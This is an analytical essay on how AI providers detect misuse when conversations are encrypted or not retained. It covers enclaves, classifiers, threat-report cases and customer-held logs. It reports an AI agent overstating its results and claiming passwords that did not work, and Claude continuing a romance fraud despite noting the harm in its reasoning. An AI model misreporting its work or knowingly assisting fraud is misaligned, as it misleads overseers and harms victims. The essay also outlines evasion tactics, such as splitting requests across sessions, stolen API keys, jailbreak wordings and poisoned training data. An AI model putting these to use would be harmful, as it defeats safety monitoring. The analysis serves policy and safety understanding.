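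Christakis and Swire describe a temporary block on users who repeatedly try to get round the chatbot's safeguards, and they argue that it can work entirely inside the enclave. That seems right within one session, because the enclave can count the refusals in the history that the phone sends. A block that outlasted the session would need a record somewhere else. If the record were on the phone, the user might be able to erase it. If Meta held it, the company would learn that this person had repeatedly asked for something forbidden, which is information about the content of private chats. The white paper doesn't explain whether blocks last beyond the session or, if they do, where the record is kept.

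Meta can still limit how many requests an account makes without knowing what they are about. Each anonymous credential works only a certain number of times before the phone must fetch another from Meta, so the company can slow down an account that makes thousands of requests. That would hinder someone who mass-produces fake reviews, but not someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

| Check | What it needs | Does it work in Incognito Chat? | What Meta learns |
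|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, or steering to help | The current chat | Yes | Nothing |
| Classifier on prompts or replies | The current chat | Yes | Nothing |
| Ending a chat after repeated attempts | The current chat | Yes | Nothing |
| Blocking the user in later chats | A record of earlier refusals | Unclear | Depends on who holds the record |
| Limiting the number of requests | A count of credentials | Yes, outside the enclave | Roughly how much an account uses the service |
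| Linking similar requests on different days | Stored text | No | – |
| Comparing different accounts | Stored text from many users | No | – |
| Human review | A readable copy | Only if the user reports the chat | The reported chat |

### Apple and Google

*Private Cloud Compute* describes the enclave system Apple introduced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a model on the user's phone or computer. As with Meta's system, the user's device checks an attestation before sending anything, a third-party relay hides the device's internet address, and the servers delete the data after responding.

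Apple also requires that its own staff have no privileged access, even during an emergency. It left out the tools engineers normally use to log in and fix a failing server, as well as any general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited beforehand can leave the machine. If Apple suspected a wave of misuse and wanted extra logs to investigate, it would have to release new software, and outside researchers could find the change because Apple publishes every release for inspection.

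Apple also promises to use people's data only to perform the operations they request. A classifier that replaces a harmful answer with a refusal is arguably part of answering the request, but sending Apple a report about the user would not be, unless the user had asked for one.

*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026. The new models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini, and some can operate other software on the user's behalf. Apple kept the same privacy requirements and sole control over which software its devices will trust. As a result, Google can't review what people do with the models, even though it helped develop them and runs the machines.

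Apple's two posts are about attackers who want users' data. They don't describe how the system handles misuse, and they don't mention classifiers, blocked accounts or harmful requests. Apple may well have such checks, since posts about a privacy system wouldn't necessarily list them. But misuse checks matter more when a model can act as well as write. An assistant that sends fraudulent invoices does more direct harm than one that drafts them, although the recipients can complain.

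Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for some Pixel phone features, such as summaries of recordings. Google's launch announcement, too, was mainly about who could access the data. Meta has published a little more on misuse than Apple, but for Incognito Chat it has published only Cathcart's outline and the names of a few files.

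### Finding out what the checks missed

A classifier that works well at launch gets worse as people find ways around it. Suppose someone finds a wording that reliably gets fake reviews past the classifier and posts it on a forum. The wording soon turns up in thousands of chats. If the provider can read those chats, staff can look at some of them, confirm that the classifier is missing them, and use them as training examples for the next version. They can also check that the new version doesn't start refusing honest requests from restaurant owners.

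In Incognito Chat, Meta might not learn about the new wording until someone outside the company reported it. Christakis and Swire expect this to make some safety improvements "slower and less precise". The problem affects both the classifiers and the language model, whose developers can't use these conversations to train it to refuse better.

The same applies if the chatbot itself goes wrong, such as by giving someone dangerous medical advice. Once the messages disappear, neither the user nor Meta has a record of what it said. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, told the BBC that people's questions to an AI should stay private, but that users have to rely heavily on it not to mislead them (BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline).

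One remedy is to let users report a chat. Christakis and Swire compare this to reporting an ordinary WhatsApp message, where a user chooses to send Meta a readable copy of an encrypted message. Reports should work fairly well for bad advice and unnecessary refusals, because the user is unhappy with the answer. They are much less useful for deliberate misuse. A restaurant owner who has a chatbot write fifty fake reviews has no reason to report it, and the diners who read them don't know where they came from. The user also has to report the chat before it disappears. WhatsApp can keep a record on the phone of a user's interactions with Private Processing, but this setting is off by default.

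Developers can also write test prompts and run them through the same model and classifiers on an ordinary server, where they can read everything and try as many harmful requests as they like. Min and colleagues, for example, found the weaknesses of three classifiers without using anyone's private chats. These tests are good at measuring known weaknesses but worse at finding new ones, because testers have to think of a trick before they can test for it, and a few dozen testers will think of fewer tricks than millions of users.

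For now, Meta can also find examples in its ordinary chats, which it can read. A jailbreak that spreads on a forum will probably be tried there too. Ordinary chats will provide fewer examples if people with something to hide move to the private mode, and none if every chat becomes private by default. The argument that encryption protects people best when everyone uses it would support that default.

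Private Processing already lets numerical counters leave the enclave, so a daily total of refusals would be technically possible, although it would fit awkwardly with Meta's aim of revealing nothing about the classifiers' output. Meta collects similar counts for WhatsApp's scam warnings, which come from a classifier on the phone. The counts are anonymous, with differential privacy, and Meta uses them to find out how the feature is performing (Meta, 2026).

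A total would also show very little about missed cases. In the earlier example of a million prompts, a classifier with Llama Guard's error rates would flag about 18,360, only 61 of them harmful. If a new jailbreak halved the number of harmful prompts it caught, the total would fall to about 18,330, a drop of less than 0.2 per cent, which would be too small to distinguish from normal daily variation. A sudden jump in refusals might be informative, for instance if an update made the classifier refuse every question about medicines.

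Christakis and Swire also suggest that federated learning could improve the model, though they call this speculative. This approach would bring back the problem of poisoned updates, because the people with the strongest motive to weaken a fraud classifier would be among those helping to train it.

### Fine-tuning on data that the provider can't read

Enclaves can hide training data as well as conversations. Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a company's language model on its patients' letters, and neither wants to share what it has with the other. An enclave can run the training without revealing the letters to the company or the model to the hospital. The company can still decide what software the enclave runs, and that software can include safety checks.

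The usefulness of checking the data depends on whether the hospital is honest. An honest hospital might have unknowingly added a poisoned public dataset, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The enclave can run a classifier on every example and send the results to the hospital, whose staff are allowed to read their own data and can remove whatever looks wrong. Human review is still possible, but the customer does it instead of the provider. If several hospitals train a model together, the enclave can also compare their records, which nobody can do in ordinary federated learning.

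A dishonest customer, such as one planting a backdoor, would ignore the results, so the enclave itself has to drop the flagged examples or refuse to train.

An enclave can drop the training examples that a classifier flags or refuse the whole dataset, but both options have drawbacks. If a hospital's dataset had 100,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, a classifier that did as well on training examples as Llama Guard did on prompts would flag about 150 poisoned examples and 1,800 harmless ones. If the enclave dropped everything flagged, the hospital would lose nearly 2 per cent of its good data, and about 100 poisoned examples would remain. If it refused to train on any dataset with a flagged example, almost no large dataset would get through. At a company that could read the data, a reviewer could sort through the 1,950 flagged examples in a few days and would probably notice what the poisoned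 ones had in common.

The classifier would also miss poisoned training examples that look harmless, such as ones that teach a model to answer in rhyme after the words "purple umbrella".

The company can test the finished model even if it never sees the data. It can put the same few thousand harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and count the refusals. If the model refused 95 per cent of them before and 60 per cent afterwards, the training has damaged its safeguards, whatever the letters contained. The hospital may object to the company's staff reading the answers, because a model sometimes repeats pieces of its training data. In that case, the enclave can run the test and release only the score, though the test would probably still miss a backdoor.

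If the model stays in the company's enclaves, the company can require a classifier to run alongside it, as in Incognito Chat. That classifier may catch a harmful answer even when a hidden trigger caused it. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, the hospital decides whether to use a classifier.

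## What has been caught by reading and keeping conversations?

Anthropic and OpenAI can read most conversations with their models, and both publish reports on users they have banned. These reports are the best public evidence of what a provider would miss if its staff could not read past conversations but its classifiers still ran, as they can in an enclave.

### Extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in one month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

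Anthropic's staff found the campaign through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning they looked for misuse without waiting for an alert. The records included a file of standing instructions in which the criminal claimed to be testing security under contract. Real security testers write similar files, so the file alone proved little. The later requests were clearer evidence of a crime, because they had Claude use stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim and then write the ransom notes. A classifier given only a ransom note would have had a good chance of flagging it, but by then the criminal had already stolen the data.

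After banning the accounts, Anthropic began building a classifier for this kind of activity, with readable examples to work from.

Being able to read conversations doesn't guarantee that a company will find misuse quickly. The same report covers a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic also found this group through threat hunting.

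### Espionage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 organisations, a handful of which the group broke into. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve important decisions.

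Checking messages one at a time would probably have missed this campaign. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms. Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It hasn't published the campaign's start date, so the public doesn't know how long detection took.

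Some of the evidence was visible without reading conversations, since the group sent thousands of requests, at times several per second. But honest customers also run agents at that speed, so staff needed the text to learn that these agents were attacking someone and who the targets were. They spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organisations. A provider with only a count of requests could have slowed the group down but not warned the victims.

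Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who asked Claude for help with malicious software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

### Fraud

A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 fake personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 real users. The users paid to keep chatting and were told that everyone on the apps was human. The studio also hired some real people for video calls to make the apps more convincing.

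Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with a companion chatbot. Anthropic found that the deception and the payments were "not visible from inside any exchange". Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that staff sampled. In a few, it identified the harm in its written reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but still sent the reply. Refusal by the model is one of the checks that works best in an enclave, but it stopped almost nothing in this case.

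The fraud became clear only when investigators combined the chats with other evidence, such as the studio's developer documentation, which described screens designed to mislead app-store reviewers. Anthropic hasn't said how long the apps had been running. The studio reached Claude through resellers. Anthropic often catches resellers' accounts by checking for account abuse, so the studio might have lost access even if nobody had read its chats. But Anthropic would then have known only that it had banned a reseller, and couldn't have passed details of the apps to Apple and Google.

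### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to change public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's 2026 report covers nine such operations, which differ in how easily a check on single messages could have found them. The last column in the table is a judgement based on the details Anthropic published.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | What the conversations contained | Could a single message have given it away? |
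|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news for rural viewers in Bangladesh, from 29 accounts | Internal investigation | Batches of invented stories, from a program named "fake_news_3.py" | Yes |
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 tweets, with instructions to make them look spontaneous | Probably |
| A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | Scripts, staff contracts demanding political loyalty, forged government documents | Some of them |
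| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Continuing investigation of the region | Real news rewritten with a different slant for each country | Probably not |

One request from the French agency would not have looked strange, because a newspaper might ask Claude to shorten or rewrite an article. Comparing the requests showed that the agency was having the same story rewritten in opposite political directions for different audiences, and signing the results with the names of journalists who didn't exist.

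OpenAI has found influence operations through internal documents that users gave ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports that described a much larger effort to suppress dissent. If the model had run in an enclave, ChatGPT could still have refused, but OpenAI would not have learned about the larger effort.

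A Russian operation in Latin America exposed itself in a similar way. Its members used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A classifier trained to detect propaganda would be unlikely to flag these reports.

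### Two harmless questions

In August 2026, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of this problem. She described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes her as saying that risks often emerge "when you look over time at multiple interactions".

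A hypothetical example shows why the combination matters. Suppose a service has a million users, and ten of them are planning a break-in. In a given month, all ten ask about both a software weakness and remote access, while 1 per cent of the other users ask about the first and 1 per cent ask about the second. If the provider investigated everyone who asked either question, only about one person in 2,000 would be an attacker. If it investigated only those who asked both, and the two interests were unrelated among innocent users, it would have a manageable list of about 110 people, one in eleven of them an attacker.

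In reality the interests are related, because people who look after computers for a living ask about both, so the list would be longer. Someone would have to read the conversations to see whether the user worked for the company in question. A provider could store a label such as "software weakness" instead of the first conversation, but the label wouldn't show whether both questions concerned the same company.

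Some people who know about monitoring split their work across sessions so that no single session reveals its purpose. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that did this while using Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods made requests that each seemed mundane, such as looking up a supplier or asking for a price.

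Stored text also lets staff search past activity once they know what to look for. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have been used for harm.

This kind of search exposes people who have done nothing wrong, including some who never chose to use Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers as its own. In those requests, Anthropic's investigators found an engineer's internal code and working passwords for several large Chinese companies.

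### Stolen keys and disobedient agents

Businesses usually connect their software to a model with an API key, a kind of password that the provider also uses for billing. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

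A stolen key gets past many account checks because the account belongs to a real customer who pays the bills. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners, but their content would still have been unusual. If a furniture shop has used Claude for a year to answer questions about sofas, and someone suddenly uses its key to sort through a political party's membership list, anyone who can compare the new requests with the old ones will see the difference. A provider that keeps no text can't make that comparison, although the shop might notice the extra charges.

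Stored records are also useful when the user is honest and the model is at fault. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to draft reminders for unpaid invoices, and the agent sends them without asking. Sending an email is an ordinary action, so a classifier given only that step would have no basis for flagging it. To recognise the mistake, someone has to compare the action with the bookkeeper's instruction, perhaps two hundred steps earlier.

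An agent's own account of its work can't replace a log. In the espionage case, Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results to the people directing it, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The bookkeeper is better placed than the provider to check an agent's account, because the bookkeeper knows what the instruction meant and can keep a log without anyone's permission.

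### When a platform keeps no records

In a May 2026 case from Anthropic, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Although only part of the operation was visible, checking a single message was enough to detect and stop the request.

Staff investigated where it had come from and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform hid what its users wrote by sending their requests through a service with zero data retention. But its developers also used Claude to build the platform, through resellers and fake accounts that zero data retention didn't cover. Those conversations showed how the platform worked and included plans to send any request that Claude would refuse to another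 company's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same research could help develop vaccines. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention and checks on who the user is. For its most capable models, it now requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention.

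The case only partly supports this conclusion. The classifier worked without any stored text, and the ban failed even though Anthropic had read a good deal. The records instead helped Anthropic understand the platform, and the company shared what it learned with other AI developers and with governments.

### What a human reviewer adds

In the earlier example with Llama Guard's error rates, only about one flag in 300 was correct. A much more accurate classifier can do even worse if harmful messages are rarer. Suppose people send a billion messages, one in a million is harmful, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest:

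- Of the 1,000 harmful messages, it flags 900.
- Of the 999,999,000 harmless messages, it flags 999,999.

About one flag in 1,100 is correct. If the provider automatically banned every flagged user, it could ban almost a million innocent people to stop 900 harmful messages. Having staff read every flag would take almost 17,000 hours at one minute each.

Storing conversations can reduce the number of false flags, because a second program can then read what came before and after each flagged message. If it keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the false ones, 810 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones remain, so about one in 13 is correct. At five minutes each, people could read these in about 900 hours, which is a week's work for 23 reviewers. The second program helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to the word "bomb", for example,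 the second will keep the false flags on crime novelists.

A reviewer can then recognise that a flagged threat is a line from a play, or that a user who never mentions a weapon is getting steadily angrier at one person. OpenAI says the outcomes of this review range from dismissing a flag as low-risk to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to judge the danger.

An enclave could run both programs if the context was in the same session or the user's device sent it. But a person has to do the last step, because a provider that received only the final list would know that about one in 13 users on it had done something harmful and wouldn't know which ones.

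### What the reports leave out

The threat reports cover only misuse that the companies caught. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. Neither company can count the operations it missed, so nobody can calculate what share of misuse is caught by reading conversations. The cases may also make reading conversations look more useful than it is, because people who describe their plans in detail to a chatbot are easier to catch than people who don't.

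Outsiders can rarely check the claims. After Anthropic's September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company keeps saying things "that cannot be verified". There are exceptions. For example, outside researchers had already reported on the radio station in the Central African Republic, and their tip led Anthropic to the account. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it has to persuade business customers to accept a retention rule that it expects to be unpopular.

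Investigations can also begin with information from outside the conversations. Besides the tips in the table, public reporting led Anthropic to many of the accounts that North Koreans were using to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. Stored conversations then helped it understand the scheme. About 80 per cent of the use was consistent with people who already had jobs, which suggests that many employers hadn't noticed the deception.

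Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Anthropic can see an influence operation while its members are planning it, but not after they publish. Most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine attention, so it is hard to say how much harm the bans prevented.

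### Seeing without acting

A provider that can read a conversation may still fail to act on it. After the killings at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI faced criticism for not having referred the case to the police. In April, plaintiffs filed wrongful-death and personal-injury suits in California against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

In a statement published the day before the suits, OpenAI said that its criteria for telling the police are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A strict rule will miss some people who go on to kill, but a loose one will send the police to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and far more people do that than go on to kill. More data doesn't settle how strict the rule should be, and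 Tumbler Ridge is therefore weak evidence that reading conversations prevents violence. It does show that a provider can have the opportunity to make a referral and not take it. If the conversations had taken place in Incognito Chat, Meta would not have had that opportunity.

### Not knowing as a defence

The lawsuits also give providers a reason to prefer not to know what users say. Christakis and Swire sum this up in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* as "no knowledge, no liability". They point out that recent cases against chatbot companies, including the Tumbler Ridge suits, depend on what the provider knew or should have known. The more carefully a company monitors its users, the more evidence it creates that a plaintiff or prosecutor can later use against it. A company that can't read conversations has no such evidence to hand over.

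The protection is probably incomplete. Plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have known enough to reduce the harm, or that choosing not to know was careless. Christakis and Swire expect the legal argument to move from individual conversations to design, so that a court would ask how the company trained its model to refuse and where it set its classifiers' thresholds. This approach would suit a case in which the chatbot gave terrible advice to many people, but it would be harder to apply when one user's messages contained a warning that only a human reader would have understood.

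Some reporting laws create a similar incentive. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) discusses the American rule that companies must report child sexual abuse material they find but don't have to look for it. A law like this for AI misuse might discourage companies from looking, and encryption would give them a respectable reason not to look.

Another model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made American banks keep records of their customers' transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. de Mello Barreto suggests that courts may demand stronger safeguards for conversations with AI, which can reveal far more intimate things than a bank statement. A duty to keep readable records would also rule out Incognito Chat in its present form, because Meta has no readable records of those chats.

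### Models that nobody watches

Hiding conversations from a provider matters less if the people the provider would have caught can use a model without one. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it themselves. There is then no provider to keep logs, ban accounts or call the police. The extra risk from private hosted services therefore depends on how much more capable the best hosted models are than the best open-weight ones.

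As of December 2026, that lead is a matter of months. The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 used models that are now more than a year old, so if the lead is less than a year, a similar group could now download something about as capable. Most of the newer cases also didn't involve the strongest hosted models. Among the cases in its 2026 report, Anthropic found no misuse of its top models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of a company copying Claude's abilities.

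The banned users' behaviour suggests that the lead still matters to them. They used false identities, foreign phone numbers and stolen keys to reach Claude, when they could have downloaded a free model. Some of this may have been for convenience, since the owner of a stolen key also pays for the computing. Others used both kinds of model. A Chinese military researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and the group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without it.

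Monitoring may itself help preserve the lead. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies to train their own models on Claude's answers without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. A model trained this way can acquire some of Claude's abilities but not its safeguards. Anthropic finds these campaigns partly through account data and partly with classifiers that read the requests, so a fully private service would make them harder to detect.

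The case for keeping readable records is therefore strongest for the newest hosted models, which can do things that no open-weight model can. It weakens within months as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's retention rule partly fits this pattern, because it covers only the company's most capable models.

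## Can misuse review run on records that the customer holds?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting business customers store their own conversation records, which the provider's software searches for misuse. The idea grew out of a dispute over Anthropic's retention rule for its most capable models.

### From a retention rule to customer-held records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began keeping every prompt and answer for 30 days. The two share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology, so Anthropic sells it widely, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The retention rule affected businesses that had zero data retention, but not people on consumer plans, whose chats Anthropic already kept.

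Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* defends the rule by arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A classifier may judge the successful prompt harmless, but the earlier refusals would reveal the attack to anyone who had kept them.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

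Many customers still objected, especially in regulated industries. A business that lets another company store its clients' data may have to notify every client and amend its contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules that limit who may see legal files, unpublished financial information or reports on drug side effects, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among the people allowed. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* warned firms bound by medical privacy law or attorney-client privilege that Anthropic's precautions were not equivalent to zero retention.

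OpenAI presented its alternative on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It said it would keep offering zero data retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI staff read them.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-industry security group had spent months working with Anthropic on the design, so the company probably started before OpenAI's preview. The group's president said they had defined who holds the data and keys, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic had a commercial reason to listen, because businesses provide most of its revenue, according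 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

OpenAI started rolling out its system in phases on 22 September. A week later, it introduced Private Intelligence, a set of privacy features for businesses, at its DevDay conference. On 25 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference, which runs the model itself on isolated hardware (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

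### What customers can use in December 2026

Private Safety Processing is the furthest along. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to that paper. The documentation also describes the system as already available to approved customers who set up their own storage.

Private Inference is in an alpha test with a small number of customers and no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

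Anthropic aimed to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available in late autumn, but in November its *Covered Models* still described a phased introduction. The 30-day rule remains the default for Fable and Mythos, including the 5.2 versions released that month. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a business without retention gets an error when it tries to use these models, unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception.

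Until the new system is ready, Anthropic makes an exception for eligible businesses, which can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The live classifiers still check each request, but Anthropic has no stored text to compare. This is in tension with its argument that effective detection requires storage. Presumably it considers these customers low-risk, and it can withdraw the exception if someone misuses it.

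### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose a law firm uses an OpenAI model under zero data retention with Private Safety Processing. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by an AI consultancy, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. Together with OpenAI's own announcement, it gives this sequence:

1. A lawyer sends a prompt, the model answers, and a safety classifier checks the exchange.
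2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule happens to select it, OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and answer.
3. The system writes this record to the firm's own cloud storage, at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy.
4. OpenAI's software reads related records together and looks for patterns. If the firm has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record.
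5. If the software finds a likely problem, the firm receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff receive a safety signal with only a category and a severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. The firm can investigate in its own systems, and can send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

The second step limits what the software can find. Some attacks consist of questions that each look harmless, so a classifier may refer none of them, and the system would store only those that the sampling rule picks. If the rule picks one exchange in ten at random, an attacker who asks two revealing questions has a 1 per cent chance of having both stored, while one who asks twenty has about a 61 per cent chance of having at least two stored. The design is therefore better at finding long campaigns than short ones, unless OpenAI samples heavily or its index holds more than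 a pointer.

OpenAI is also developing a version for customers who don't want to run their own storage. It would keep the records on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement in less technical detail. The customer can keep its activity data in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with its own keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's software analyses a "rolling window" of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords and keys. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

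Customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. If a bank chooses only customer storage, Anthropic's staff could still review flagged text. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage and traffic.

The table compares the two designs with the original rule. It assumes that the customer has chosen all the privacy options.

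| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Every prompt and answer | Activity data for monitoring | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule picks |
| Where | With Anthropic or the cloud company that hosts the model | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | OpenAI's key alone is not enough |
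| For how long | 30 days, or longer after a flag | A rolling window of unstated length | 30 days |
| What searches the records | Anthropic's software | Anthropic's software | OpenAI's software |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Who may read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
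| Who acts on an alert | Anthropic | The customer; the announcement gives Anthropic no stated role | OpenAI, and the customer can appeal |

The designs differ most in who learns of an alert. OpenAI always learns that something has happened, but not what. Anthropic's announcement mentions only the customer, and leaves open whether Anthropic would also receive a summary.

### Staff can't read it, but software can

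Both companies promise that their employees need not see the text, but their software has to decrypt the records to compare them. Convective points out that OpenAI's promise covers "personnel", while automated systems still process the content.

This matters because people can change the software. If a program at OpenAI can open the law firm's records to produce a category and a severity, a later version could also send out a paragraph of text. A court might order such a change, or an intruder might make it. A customer that becomes suspicious can withdraw its key, which gives some protection, but by then the program may have read many of the records.

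Zero data retention covers only the storage of prompts. OpenAI intends Private Inference to protect them during processing too, by running the model in secure enclaves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the trend as a shift from companies promising not to look at user data to being unable to. If an enclave is sound, staff cannot read the prompts, but the software inside it still can.

OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention enclaves, so it leaves open whether the software that searches stored records will run in one. The company is at least interested in using enclaves for misuse review. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that enclaves and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

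### When the customer is the problem

Customer-held records work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a furniture shop's API key, the shop will want to know, and its manager can quickly tell which requests the staff didn't send. A bank will usually want to catch an employee using Claude to plan a fraud, and its security staff may already be watching that employee for other reasons. In these cases the customer can probably judge an alert better than the provider.

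The arrangement works badly when the customer is the abuser. The studio that ran fake dating apps on Claude would have received the alerts about its own fraud. With OpenAI's design, the provider would at least have received "fraud, high" and could have closed the account. With Anthropic's design, the provider would have had to rely on its live classifiers and information from other sources.

Both companies reduce this risk by choosing which customers get the arrangement. OpenAI approves each customer for zero data retention individually, and Anthropic developed its system with large, well-known companies, which have a lot to lose and would be hard for a fraudulent customer to impersonate.

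Companies that build products on a model and sell them to others are harder to judge. Such a company would receive alerts about its own paying customers, whom it might not want to lose. With the platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from unsupported countries, the alerts would have gone to the people hiding the scientists. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for their users' compliance, which helps only if the customer is honest.

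OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention. Its documentation describes two fallbacks that OpenAI can apply to a specific customer and model after written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI itself stores the customer's content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI can use Safety Retention if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

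OpenAI has therefore kept human review as an exception, while Anthropic made it part of the default. But written notice also warns an abuser, who can stop or move to another provider before OpenAI's staff have read anything. The earlier records would still be in the abuser's storage.

### Missing records

OpenAI requires customers to set up their storage to keep records for the full 30 days. But because customers own the storage, a dishonest one could still delete a record early or withdraw the key needed to read it.

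The index should show that records are missing, but it can't show what they contained. OpenAI could treat missing records as a reason to withdraw zero data retention. A customer whose business depends on the model would have good reason to avoid that, but someone who needs the model for only three days would not.

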